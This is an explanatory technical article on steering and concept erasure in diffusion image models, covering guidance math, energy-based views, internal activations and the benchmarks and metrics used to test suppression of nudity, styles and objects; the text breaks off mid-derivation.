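# Strengthening and suppressing concepts in diffusion models by steering their energy or latents

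## How a diffusion model makes an image and where it can be steered

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion and Flux both work this way, and they take a text prompt describing the image. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, which then stay the same for every image. Steering means strengthening or weakening a concept during generation without changing those weights. The concept may be an object, an artist's style, a particular person or nudity. An illustrator may want to strengthen a concept, and the operator of a public image service may want to remove one entirely.

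Steering is possible because the image forms gradually. A diffusion model runs its network many times to make one image (25 to 1,000 times in the models of 2021), and a program can read and alter the unfinished result between any two runs.

### From noise to image

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took so much computation that training the strongest of them required between 150 and 1,000 days of GPU time. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved diffusion into a smaller space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder restores it. With a compression factor of 8, one of several they tried, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. Diffusion runs on this grid, and the decoder then turns the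 result into pixels.

Training runs the process in the wrong direction first. Take the compressed version $z_0$ of a real image, pick a step $t$, and mix in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The mixture $z_t$ is the noisy latent. The schedule $a_t$ is close to 1 at the first steps, where the image is almost intact, and close to 0 at the last, where almost only noise remains. At $a_t = 0.36$, the mixture is 0.6 times the image plus 0.8 times the noise. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and the encoded caption, and outputs an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added.

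The guess cannot be perfect, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy latent. The best a network can do under squared error is to output the average of all the noises that fit, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain. Solving the mixing formula for $z_0$ turns this noise prediction into a clean estimate, the finished image that the model predicts from the present noisy latent:

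$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

The clean estimate is likewise an average over all the images that fit, so it is blurry while the noise is strong, and any detector that inspects it early has only that blurry image to work with. The estimate is also much more sensitive to changes in the noise prediction early on. The formula scales a small change by $\sqrt{1-a_t}/\sqrt{a_t}$, which is about 10 near the start of generation, when $a_t = 0.01$, and about 0.1 near the end, when $a_t = 0.99$.

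To generate a new image, the system encodes the prompt, draws a grid of pure noise, runs the denoising steps and decodes what comes out; *A-STAR* (2023) sets out the order in these terms. Each step computes a clean estimate and then puts back slightly less noise than before. In DDIM, a widely used sampling rule, the deterministic version of a step is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

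The older DDPM rule also adds fresh random noise at every step and typically needs about 1,000 steps. Under either rule, early steps settle the overall layout and late steps fill in detail, so the timing of an intervention affects what it can still change.

### Score, energy and a caveat about both

The noise prediction has a second reading, and much of the work on steering depends on it. Let $p(z)$ be the probability density of noisy latents at one noise level. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_z \log p(z)$, which is the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, gives the link to the noise prediction:

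$$\nabla_z \log p(z_t) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

The noise prediction is the score with its sign flipped and its length rescaled, so subtracting the predicted noise moves the latent towards more probable images.

Energy is another way to write the same probability. An energy function $E$ assigns a number to every latent, low where the latent is favoured and high where it is not, with

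$$p(z) = \frac{e^{-E(z)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A latent whose energy is lower by one unit is about 2.7 times as probable. Computing $Z$ for images is hopeless in practice, but the score does not need it. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(z) = -E(z) - \log Z$, and since $Z$ is the same for every $z$, it vanishes from the gradient:

$$\nabla_z \log p(z) = -\nabla_z E(z)$$

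The score is minus the gradient of the energy, so denoising can be pictured as a walk downhill on an energy landscape that changes as the noise falls. Pham describes this landscape as a single broad basin at high noise that sharpens into many separate valleys at lower noise.

Energies are useful for steering because they can be added. If one energy is low for realistic images and another is low for images containing snow, their sum is low for realistic images containing snow, and its gradient is the sum of the two gradients. Subtracting an energy works as a kind of "not". Dai and Du (2026) build their tutorial, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, around such combinations. They also note that if the subtracted distribution is too narrow compared with the one it modifies, the result is no longer a probability distribution.

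All of this describes an ideal network. A real one outputs a vector field, an arrow for every possible noisy latent, and its construction doesn't guarantee that those arrows are the gradient of any energy. If they were, the climbs and descents around any closed loop would cancel out, as they do on a hillside. With a real network they may not cancel, and then no energy function fits the arrows. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) makes this point about its own method, and Pham and Dai and Du repeat it for diffusion models in general.

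A standard diffusion model provides the arrows but no energy value. This hardly matters for making pictures, since the usual sampler needs only the arrows. But without an energy value, we can't look up which of two latents is more probable under the model, or run the accept-or-reject checks that some exact sampling methods require. A steering method that needs a number for how strongly a concept is present also has to get it elsewhere, for example from a separate scoring network. Researchers have built diffusion models that output a single energy and obtain the score by differentiating it. According to Dai and Du, these models need an extra backward pass through the network and have reached comparable but not better image quality.

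Many newer models use flow matching, which keeps most of the idea but changes the training target. In its common straight-line form, the mixture is $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - z_0$ along the line. Generation follows the predicted velocity $\hat v$ backwards from noise to image, and the clean estimate is $z_t - t\,\hat v$. Dai and Du show that the ideal noise prediction, clean estimate and velocity are all rescaled and shifted versions of the score, with coefficients that depend only on the noise level. A change to one can therefore be converted into a change to the others, so most of what holds for steering a noise prediction also holds for steering a velocity.

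### Classifier-free guidance

Nearly every text-to-image system already contains one steering mechanism, which it uses to make the image follow the prompt. The first version, classifier guidance, added the gradient of an image classifier to the score. This meant training a second network on noisy images. Ho and Salimans removed the need for it. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without a condition. At generation time they ran it both ways and exaggerated the difference:

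$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the result is the network's ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push beyond that prediction. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses this form. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - w\,\hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$, which is equivalent, with $s = 1 + w$. A reported guidance strength of 3 can therefore mean either $s = 3$ or $s = 4$.

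As a made-up example of one step, suppose the noisy latent is just two numbers, $(1.0, -0.5)$, at $a_t = 0.36$, and the next step is at $a_{t-1} = 0.64$. The network outputs $(0.50, -0.25)$ with an empty prompt and $(0.35, -0.25)$ with the prompt "a dog". At $s = 3$, the first number of the guided prediction is $0.50 + 3 \times (0.35 - 0.50) = 0.05$. The first number of the clean estimate is then $(1.0 - 0.8 \times 0.05)/0.6 = 1.60$, and the DDIM rule gives $0.8 \times 1.60 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 1.31$ for the next noisy latent. The three settings compare as follows for the first number.

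| Setting | Noise prediction | Clean estimate | Next noisy latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt ($s = 0$) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| "A dog", no extra guidance ($s = 1$) | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| "A dog", guided ($s = 3$) | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.31 |

The second number is $-0.55$ in every row because the two predictions agree there, leaving no difference for guidance to amplify. For the first number, guidance extrapolates to an estimate of 1.60, which lies outside the range between the two predictions. The further guidance extrapolates, the less the model's own predictions support the result.

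In terms of probability, the formula is meant to produce images distributed in proportion to $p(z)\,p(c \mid z)^{s}$, where $c$ is the prompt. It favours images from which the prompt is easy to guess, and when $s$ is above 1 it favours them more than the true conditional distribution does. This makes the images less varied. In a toy problem with three overlapping classes, Ho and Salimans show that as the guidance strength rises, each class moves away from the others and concentrates in a smaller region. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance produces markedly better images than classifier guidance does. It attributes this to the fact that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a generative model has to account for all of it.

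However, the sampler does not draw from that target distribution exactly. Dai and Du point out that multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first and then multiplying, so the guided scores at successive steps do not belong to a single noising process. They reproduce a small experiment in which ordinary denoising with summed scores failed to sample the product of two simple distributions, while a slower method with corrective random steps at each noise level succeeded. It seems safest to choose $s$ by measuring its effects, without giving it an exact probabilistic meaning.

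Negative guidance replaces the empty prompt in the formula with the name of an unwanted concept, which pushes the image away from that concept.

### Two kinds of "latent", and what is inside the network

Papers on steering often use "the latent space" to mean different things. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, finds the term applied to the starting noise, the encoded prompt, the compressed image and the values inside the network's layers. For steering, the important distinction is between the noisy latent and the activations. The noisy latent is the grid that the network receives at each step. An activation is a vector of internal values at one layer, position and step. The sampler passes the noisy latent on to the next step, so an edit to it carries over directly. The network recomputes its activations at every step from the noisy latent and the prompt, so an edit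 to an activation affects the image only through that step's noise prediction and normally has to be repeated to have a lasting effect.

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net as the denoising network. It shrinks the grid through a series of layers, then enlarges it through a matching series, while skip connections carry information directly from the first half to the second. The narrowest point is the bottleneck, and researchers call the space of its activations h-space. Directions in h-space often match recognisable attributes. For example, *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a difference vector at the bottleneck during sampling can produce a smile. The skip connections bypass the bottleneck, so h-space does not determine the whole image.

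Kwon, Jeong and Uh introduced editing in h-space in 2022 with a method named Asyrp. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes its central trick as using the edited activations to compute the clean estimate and the original ones to put the noise back. Without that asymmetry, the edit partly cancels itself, because a lower noise prediction raises the clean-estimate term of the sampling rule and lowers the returning-noise term. In the made-up example above, lowering the noise prediction by 0.45 raises the next latent by 0.48 through the first term and lowers it by 0.27 through the second. The asymmetric version needs two runs of the network per step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* finds that edits also work with a single run, but more weakly.

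Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention. At each such layer the image positions supply queries $Q$ and the encoded words of the prompt supply keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each position thus receives a weighted mix of word information. The weights for one word, laid out over the grid, form a map of where that word influences the picture, and *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) uses these maps to guide where objects appear.

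The diffusion transformer has since replaced the U-Net in the leading models. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the latent into patches and processed them with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They found that image quality improved steadily with more computation. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via $\mu$P* (2025) describes how PixArt-α keeps cross-attention for text input, while the MMDiT design lets text and image patches attend to each other jointly, with separate weights for each. A plain diffusion transformer has no narrow middle layer, so a method that relies on h-space must intervene elsewhere.

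The best layers to steer have to be found by experiment. Schaerf generated two images in parallel and copied the activations of one into the other, one layer at a time. In almost every model, some layers controlled structure, others content, and others colour and surface, but the locations of these layers differed between models. The most critical layers were in the bottleneck and early decoder (the enlarging half) in Stable Diffusion XL, in the late encoder (the shrinking half) in versions 1.4 and 2, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. Layers specialised in the same way in the transformers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Knowing which layer works well for steering one model is therefore only weak evidence of which will work in another.

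### The places where one can act

Changing the weights and filtering are not steering in the strict sense, but anyone choosing a method has to weigh them against it.

- Prompt embedding: edit the vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt, before denoising begins.
- Noise prediction: combine or correct the network's output at each step, as classifier-free guidance does.
- Noisy latent: shift the forming image itself between steps, for example down the gradient of an energy.
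- Activations: add or remove directions inside the network, or single features that a sparse autoencoder has isolated.
- Weights: retrain or edit the network so that it no longer produces the concept.
- Filters before and after: refuse a prompt before generation, or check the finished image and withhold it.

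## Setting the target and the tests

Before choosing where to intervene, it helps to specify which concept to remove, what must be preserved, which model will generate the images, who will run it and how many failures are tolerable. Published tests usually cover only some of these points, and two papers that test the same method on the same model can report very different results.

### Stating the job

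A name alone rarely defines a concept. An operator who wants to suppress cats also has to account for "kitten", breed names, and prompts that describe a cat without naming one. Closely related concepts that the model should still draw need a separate list, because suppression damages them first. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) found that models edited to erase bicycles had trouble drawing motorbikes.

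Tests of a steered model apply only when the steering code runs. The operator of a hosted service can run it on every request, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

The tolerable failure rate determines how large the test must be. If a test of $n$ images finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 79 images and no failures, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 images with no failures and a detector that would catch every failure.

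Concrete targets are easier to specify than broad ones. In *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) used two phrases to suppress one celebrity, the person's name and "A photo of" followed by the name, but used 17 words for nudity. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue that even a long list should not be treated as one target. They split sexual content into parts such as naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses, and violence into parts such as blood, brutal actions and weapons, each with its own safe replacement. Abstract ideas are harder still. In their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) report that one erasure method that worked on well-localised concepts struggled with "church" and "freedom".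 An artist's style is difficult for another reason: it covers the whole picture, and people disagree about the style's boundaries.

### Prompts that bring the concept out

The standard prompt set for unsafe content is I2P, which contains 4,703 prompts in seven categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hate. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found nudity in only 17.8% of the images that an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts.

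Papers often report I2P results as the number of exposed body parts detected across all the images, so one image can add several to the total. The baseline count also varies between papers. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections, while *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports 743.

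Adversarial sets contain prompts that researchers optimised or selected to get past safeguards. Tan and colleagues used four of them and measured how often the untouched Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Unsafe images, no steering |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 95.2% |
| P4D | 147 | 93.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 67.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 74.7% |

These rates apply to a determined attacker rather than an ordinary user. They are useful for comparing defences but can't be used to predict how many unsafe images a public service would produce.

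### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of generated images that a detector marks as unsafe. For nudity, the detector is nearly always NudeNet, a network that outputs a confidence score for each of several exposed body parts. An image counts as unsafe if any score exceeds a threshold the researcher picks, so an image with a top score of 0.7 is unsafe at a threshold of 0.6 but safe at 0.8. Tan and colleagues use different thresholds within their own results, 0.45 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 0.60 for the other three sets.

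Some papers report the success rate of the defence instead of the attack. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a defence success rate, the share of images in which the detector finds nothing, so a rate of 0.9 corresponds to an ASR of 0.1. For violence, it replaces NudeNet with Q16, a more general classifier of inappropriate images.

A low ASR can come from a broken generator. If steering pushes the image into coloured noise, NudeNet finds no body parts and the image counts as safe. Kil and colleagues report that yes-or-no detectors often make this mistake. They instead use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, to sort images into four classes: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and not relevant to the prompt. The last class catches the collapsed images. ASR also doesn't measure how the model performs on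 harmless prompts, so papers pair it with measures of ordinary image quality.

### FID and CLIP score

Both of the usual quality measures start from captions in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The steered model draws an image for each caption. For the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a standard image classifier then converts every generated image and every reference photograph into a vector of features. With means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$ for the two sets of vectors,

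$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. FID compares whole sets of images and doesn't check each image against its caption, so a model could draw the wrong objects and still score well. It also depends heavily on the number of images, because small sets give poor estimates of the covariances. Tan and colleagues' method, which steers with an energy function, scores 20.73 on 30,000 captions and 74.91 on 1,000.

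The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100, and higher is better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31 on COCO captions, and methods with visibly different effects often score within a point of one another. According to *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026), CLIP is also poor at registering brushwork and texture, which makes it a weak test for style. The paper's own method raises the similarity between image and prompt as CLIP measures it, so some of its gain in CLIP score follows directly from its design.

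COCO captions describe things like kitchens, dogs and buses, so they rarely include concepts closely related to the suppressed one. A method that removes nudity but also ruins images of swimwear could pass a test on these captions with almost no drop in score.

### UnlearnCanvas and the artifact rate

UnlearnCanvas tests retention more directly. It combines 20 objects with 50 artistic styles in prompts such as "An image of a horse in Van Gogh style". Classifiers then identify the object and the style in each generated image. If the target is horses, the three scores work as follows.

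- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of horse prompts whose images the classifier does not recognise as horses.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images of the other objects that it still recognises.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the corresponding share for styles.

Papers often average the three scores. This favors precise methods, since one that ruins every image gets a high UA but low scores on the other two. However, UA has the same flaw as ASR, because it counts a smear that no longer looks like a horse as a success. Cassano and colleagues therefore added an artifact rate, the percentage of images in which a vision-language model flags visual damage. One method based on a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features) averaged 91.5% on the three scores but had an artifact rate of 49.8%.

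The automatic judge's percentages can be far off. Cassano and colleagues had 18 people rate 150 images. By majority vote, 90.7% of the images from that same method had artifacts, compared with the judge's estimate of 39.5%. For images made without steering, people found no artifacts, while the judge's estimate was 10%. The judge still ranked the methods in the same order as the people did, so it is usable for comparisons.

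UnlearnCanvas also limits the choice of generator, because its style tests need a model fine-tuned on its images. Cassano and colleagues could not compute a fair CRA for SDXL Turbo, which had not been fine-tuned on them.

### EMMA: descriptions and lookalikes

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, called for finer benchmarks that would reveal unintended damage to related attributes. EMMA, presented at a 2026 conference, partly meets this need. Wei and colleagues compared nine earlier papers that proposed erasure methods. Only three tested prompts that avoid the concept's name, and none tested visually similar concepts.

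EMMA covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and the seven I2P categories. Its 13 measures include running time, FID and shifts in gender and ethnic bias, but its main contribution is its prompts. For the target "cat", these progress from the plain name to the name with a prefix ("cutecat"), a variant ("kitten"), and short and long descriptions that never use the word. One description of a dog is "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions, and people checked that they referred to the right concept. Wei and colleagues measured retention on both random concepts and the five most similar to the target. A classifier suited to each domain detects whether the concept is present.

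They tested five methods, all of which change the model's weights. The table gives averages over the 79 objects for the three strongest, ESD, UCE and MACE. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of cases where the target was absent, and the next two show the percentage where another concept survived.

| Model | Absent, named | Absent, long description | Random concept kept | Similar concept kept | FID |
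|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched SD 1.4 | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 42.85 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 34.81 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 34.64 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 43.90 |

MACE removes almost every named object, but nearly three in ten come back when a long description replaces the name. ESD loses about a fifth of the similar objects that the untouched model could draw, yet its FID is better than the untouched model's, so FID alone does not reveal this harm.

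Readers need the untouched model's scores to interpret such results. For celebrities, the untouched model already fails to produce the right face from 92.5% of long descriptions, so a high score there can't be credited to the erasure method. For logos, it draws only 43.5% of the random concepts correctly, so the erasure method has little to retain.

Wei and colleagues included no steering method, so their figures are evidence only about erasure. Their prompts would work equally well for testing steering, and there is reason to expect that steering would struggle with them too. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe prompts with much more implicit wording can still get past SAFREE, their steering method.

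### Why figures from different papers do not line up

SAFREE is a good test case because many later papers compare against it. It finds the words that bring a prompt closer to a set of unsafe keywords in the text encoder's space, and removes the component of their vectors along the unsafe directions. The prompt determines how many denoising steps use the cleaned version. During those steps, SAFREE also weakens some coarse features inside the network.

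Ahn and colleagues ran SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.165 on Ring-A-Bell and an FID of 17.12. Tan and colleagues ran the same method on the same model and reported 0.088 and 23.51. SAFREE failed almost twice as often in Ahn and colleagues' results, but had a better FID. The original SAFREE paper and *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) each report different results again.

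| Source | ASR | Unsafe images out of 79 | ASR, untouched model | FID | FID, untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 0.114 | 9 | 0.831 | 36.35 | (is the reference) |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.088 | 7 | 0.747 | 23.51 | 20.50 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 0.165 | 13 | not given | 17.12 | not given |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 0.278 | 22 | 0.797 | 25.29 | 25.04 |

Tan and colleagues state that they used 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and one image for each. The other image counts assume the same, and the reported SAFREE rates are consistent with this. On that assumption, the gap between 0.088 and 0.165 is six images. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, 7 out of 79 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 17%, and 13 out of 79 with 10% to 26%. These ranges overlap, so chance could account for the gap, but it is a poor explanation for the 22 images in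 *Decoupled Safety Control*.

Different thresholds do not fully explain the differences between these results. *Decoupled Safety Control* and Tan and colleagues both used 0.6 but counted 22 and 7 images, respectively. Kil and colleagues used 0.8 and got 0.089, which is also 7 images, although raising the threshold on identical images can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. Ahn and colleagues state no threshold, but their SAFREE result is worse than Tan and colleagues' on Ring-A-Bell and better on MMA-Diffusion (0.529 against 0.590). A different threshold alone could not explain this, because changing it on the same images would shift both results in the same direction.

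The images must therefore differ, and the sampling rule is a likely reason. All three 2026 papers in the table used 50 denoising steps. *Decoupled Safety Control* used the randomised DDPM rule. Ahn and colleagues kept each method's original rule, but substituted a faster solver where that rule was incompatible with their own method. Tan and colleagues ran SAFREE's published code with a fixed random seed. Such choices also affect the untouched model, whose ASR ranges from 0.747 to 0.831 across the papers. Results can shift even within one paper. Tan and colleagues' own CLIP-based method scores 0.101 on Ring-A-Bell (8 images) in their main comparison and 0.025 (2 images) in a supplementary one.

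The FID scores differ partly because Yoon and colleagues measured the distance to Stable Diffusion's own images, using 1,000 samples, so their 36.35 isn't comparable with the other scores. Sample size also matters, since Ahn and colleagues report 17.12 on 30,000 captions and 20.68 on 10,000. But it can't explain the gap between their 17.12 and Tan and colleagues' 23.51, because both teams used 30,000. That gap may come from the sampling rule, the choice of reference photographs or the way each team resized its images.

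Comparing FID scores across papers would lead to the absurd conclusion that suppressing nudity improves unrelated images. Ahn and colleagues report an FID of 17.12 for SAFREE, which is better than the 20.50 that Tan and colleagues measured for the unsteered model. Subtracting each paper's own baseline is safer, but the results still disagree. SAFREE raises FID by 3.0 points in one paper and by 0.25 in another.

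Style removal has the same problem, with a different judge. After SAFREE suppressed Van Gogh, GPT-4o still picked Van Gogh for 35% of the images in Yoon and colleagues' test. It was choosing among five artists, so random guessing would have scored 20%. Ahn and colleagues instead asked a later ChatGPT model whether each image matched the intended artist, and got 5%.

A comparison of two methods is trustworthy only when one team has run both with the same prompts, seeds, sampler and detector, and has included the unmodified model as a baseline. Testing several seeds per prompt would be more useful than reporting scores to a third decimal place.

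### The age of the test models

Nearly all the figures above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both released in 2022. Cassano and colleagues chose 1.5 as their main model because most existing erasure methods had used it. This keeps new papers comparable with old ones, but it means testing on a U-Net, which the leading generators no longer use.

Some tests use newer models. Yoon and colleagues ran SAFREE on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and two video generators. Kil and colleagues also tested on Stable Diffusion 3, and Tan and colleagues tested on versions 3 and 3.5. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes tests on PixArt-α, and *SafeRoPE* (2026) covers two versions of FLUX.1. The newest of these image models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, date from 2024.

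Results on the old models carry over unevenly to newer ones. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, SAFREE cut the ASR on Ring-A-Bell by 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 55% on SDXL and only 33% on Stable Diffusion 3. On MMA-Diffusion, the cuts were larger on the newer models, at 39%, 66% and 69% respectively. Side effects can also change. Tan and colleagues' energy method barely moved FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but nearly doubled it on version 3, from 29.04 to 56.26. An operator planning to use a newer model therefore has to repeat the tests on that model.

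## Steering with the model's own predictions

Text prompts work poorly for keeping something out of a picture. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", which almost always produces a mustache because the text encoder handles negation badly. Negative guidance puts the unwanted concept in a separate prompt. At each step, the network also predicts the noise for that prompt, and the sampler uses the prediction to steer the image away from the concept. The basic method needs no training and no second network.

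### Where the push comes from

Call the unwanted concept $c$ and the noisy latent $x$, and let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the latent belongs to an image containing the concept. Bayes' rule says that $p(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on $x$:

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

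The network supplies both scores on the right, one from the concept's prompt and one from the empty prompt. Following this gradient makes the concept more probable, so negative guidance moves against it with some strength $\lambda$. Written with noise predictions, the rule is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \lambda\,(\hat\epsilon_{c} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

In theory, this samples from $p(x)/p(c \mid x)^{\lambda}$, which favours images where the concept is improbable. If there is also a prompt to follow, the sampler adds the usual classifier-free guidance term.

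The standard implementation takes a shortcut. As *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes, it puts the negative prompt in place of the empty one:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{c} + s\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{c})$$

This saves one run of the network per step, but the strengths of the guidance and the push away from $c$ can't be set separately. Rearranging the terms gives ordinary guidance at strength $s$ plus a push away from $c$ at strength $\lambda = s - 1$. With $s = 7.5$, the negative push has strength 6.5, and weakening it also makes the image follow the wanted prompt less closely.

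### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose each image is a single number. Half the data come from a bell curve of width 1 centred at $-2$, which we want to keep, and half from a bell curve of width 1 centred at $+2$, which is the unwanted concept. Then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x-2)^2/2} + e^{-(x+2)^2/2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}} = \text{sigmoid}(4x)$$

The gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$ is $4\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(4x))$, so negative guidance with $\lambda = 1$ pushes $x$ to the left with that strength. But we want to condition on "not $c$", which has probability $1 - p(c \mid x)$. The gradient of its logarithm is $-4\,\text{sigmoid}(4x)$, which also pushes $x$ to the left, but most strongly where $c$ is likely, which is where negative guidance is weakest.

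| Position $x$ | $p(c \mid x)$ | Fixed negative guidance | Conditioning on "not $c$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ (wanted) | 0.0003 | 4.0 | 0.001 |
| $0$ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $+2$ (unwanted) | 0.9997 | 0.001 | 4.0 |

Fixed guidance pushes hardest where the concept is absent and barely at all where it is present. This is because it descends $\log p(c \mid x)$, which is almost flat when $p(c \mid x)$ is close to 1 and steep far from the concept.

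Multiplying out $p(x)/p(c \mid x)$ gives three bell curves, centred at $2$, $-2$ and $-6$, with weights in the ratio $1 : 2 : 8.9$ million. Nearly all of the target distribution is therefore centred at $-6$, where the original data are about 3,000 times rarer than at $-2$. Increasing $\lambda$ by 1 moves that centre another 4 units away.

A sampler doesn't reach even this target. If we start from pure noise and follow the deterministic rule in very small steps, the median result lands near $-4.7$, and about 19% of results still end up to the right of zero. Conditioning on "not $c$" gives exactly the wanted bell curve, with only 2% to the right of zero. In a similar one-dimensional test by Koulischer and colleagues, fixed guidance also missed the target, but they warn that it may not fail as badly on real images.

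It works in practice partly because of the noise. In this example, mixing in noise moves the two centres to $\pm 2\sqrt{a_t}$ and leaves the widths at 1, so $p(c \mid x)$ becomes $\text{sigmoid}(4\sqrt{a_t}\,x)$. At $a_t = 0.01$, the fixed push is 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16 at $x = -1$, $0$ and $1$, and the correct push is 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24. The two rules nearly agree while the image's content is still undetermined, and differ more later.

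### Making the push depend on the concept

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to push selectively. It subtracts $\mu\,(\hat\epsilon_{c} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$ from the ordinary guided prediction, where $c$ is a preset list of unsafe terms. The weight $\mu$ varies across the latent grid and is zero wherever the predictions for the user's prompt and for the unsafe terms differ by more than a threshold. In the example, such a threshold would remove the needless push at $-2$ but would not add the missing one at $+2$, because $\hat\epsilon_{c} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ is almost zero there.

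Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* that the weight grows with the gap between the two predictions, even though a large gap suggests that the image is safe. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the attack success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts only from 0.962 to 0.881.

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, starts from "not $c$". The chain rule gives

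$$\nabla_x \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x)\big) = -\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)}\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

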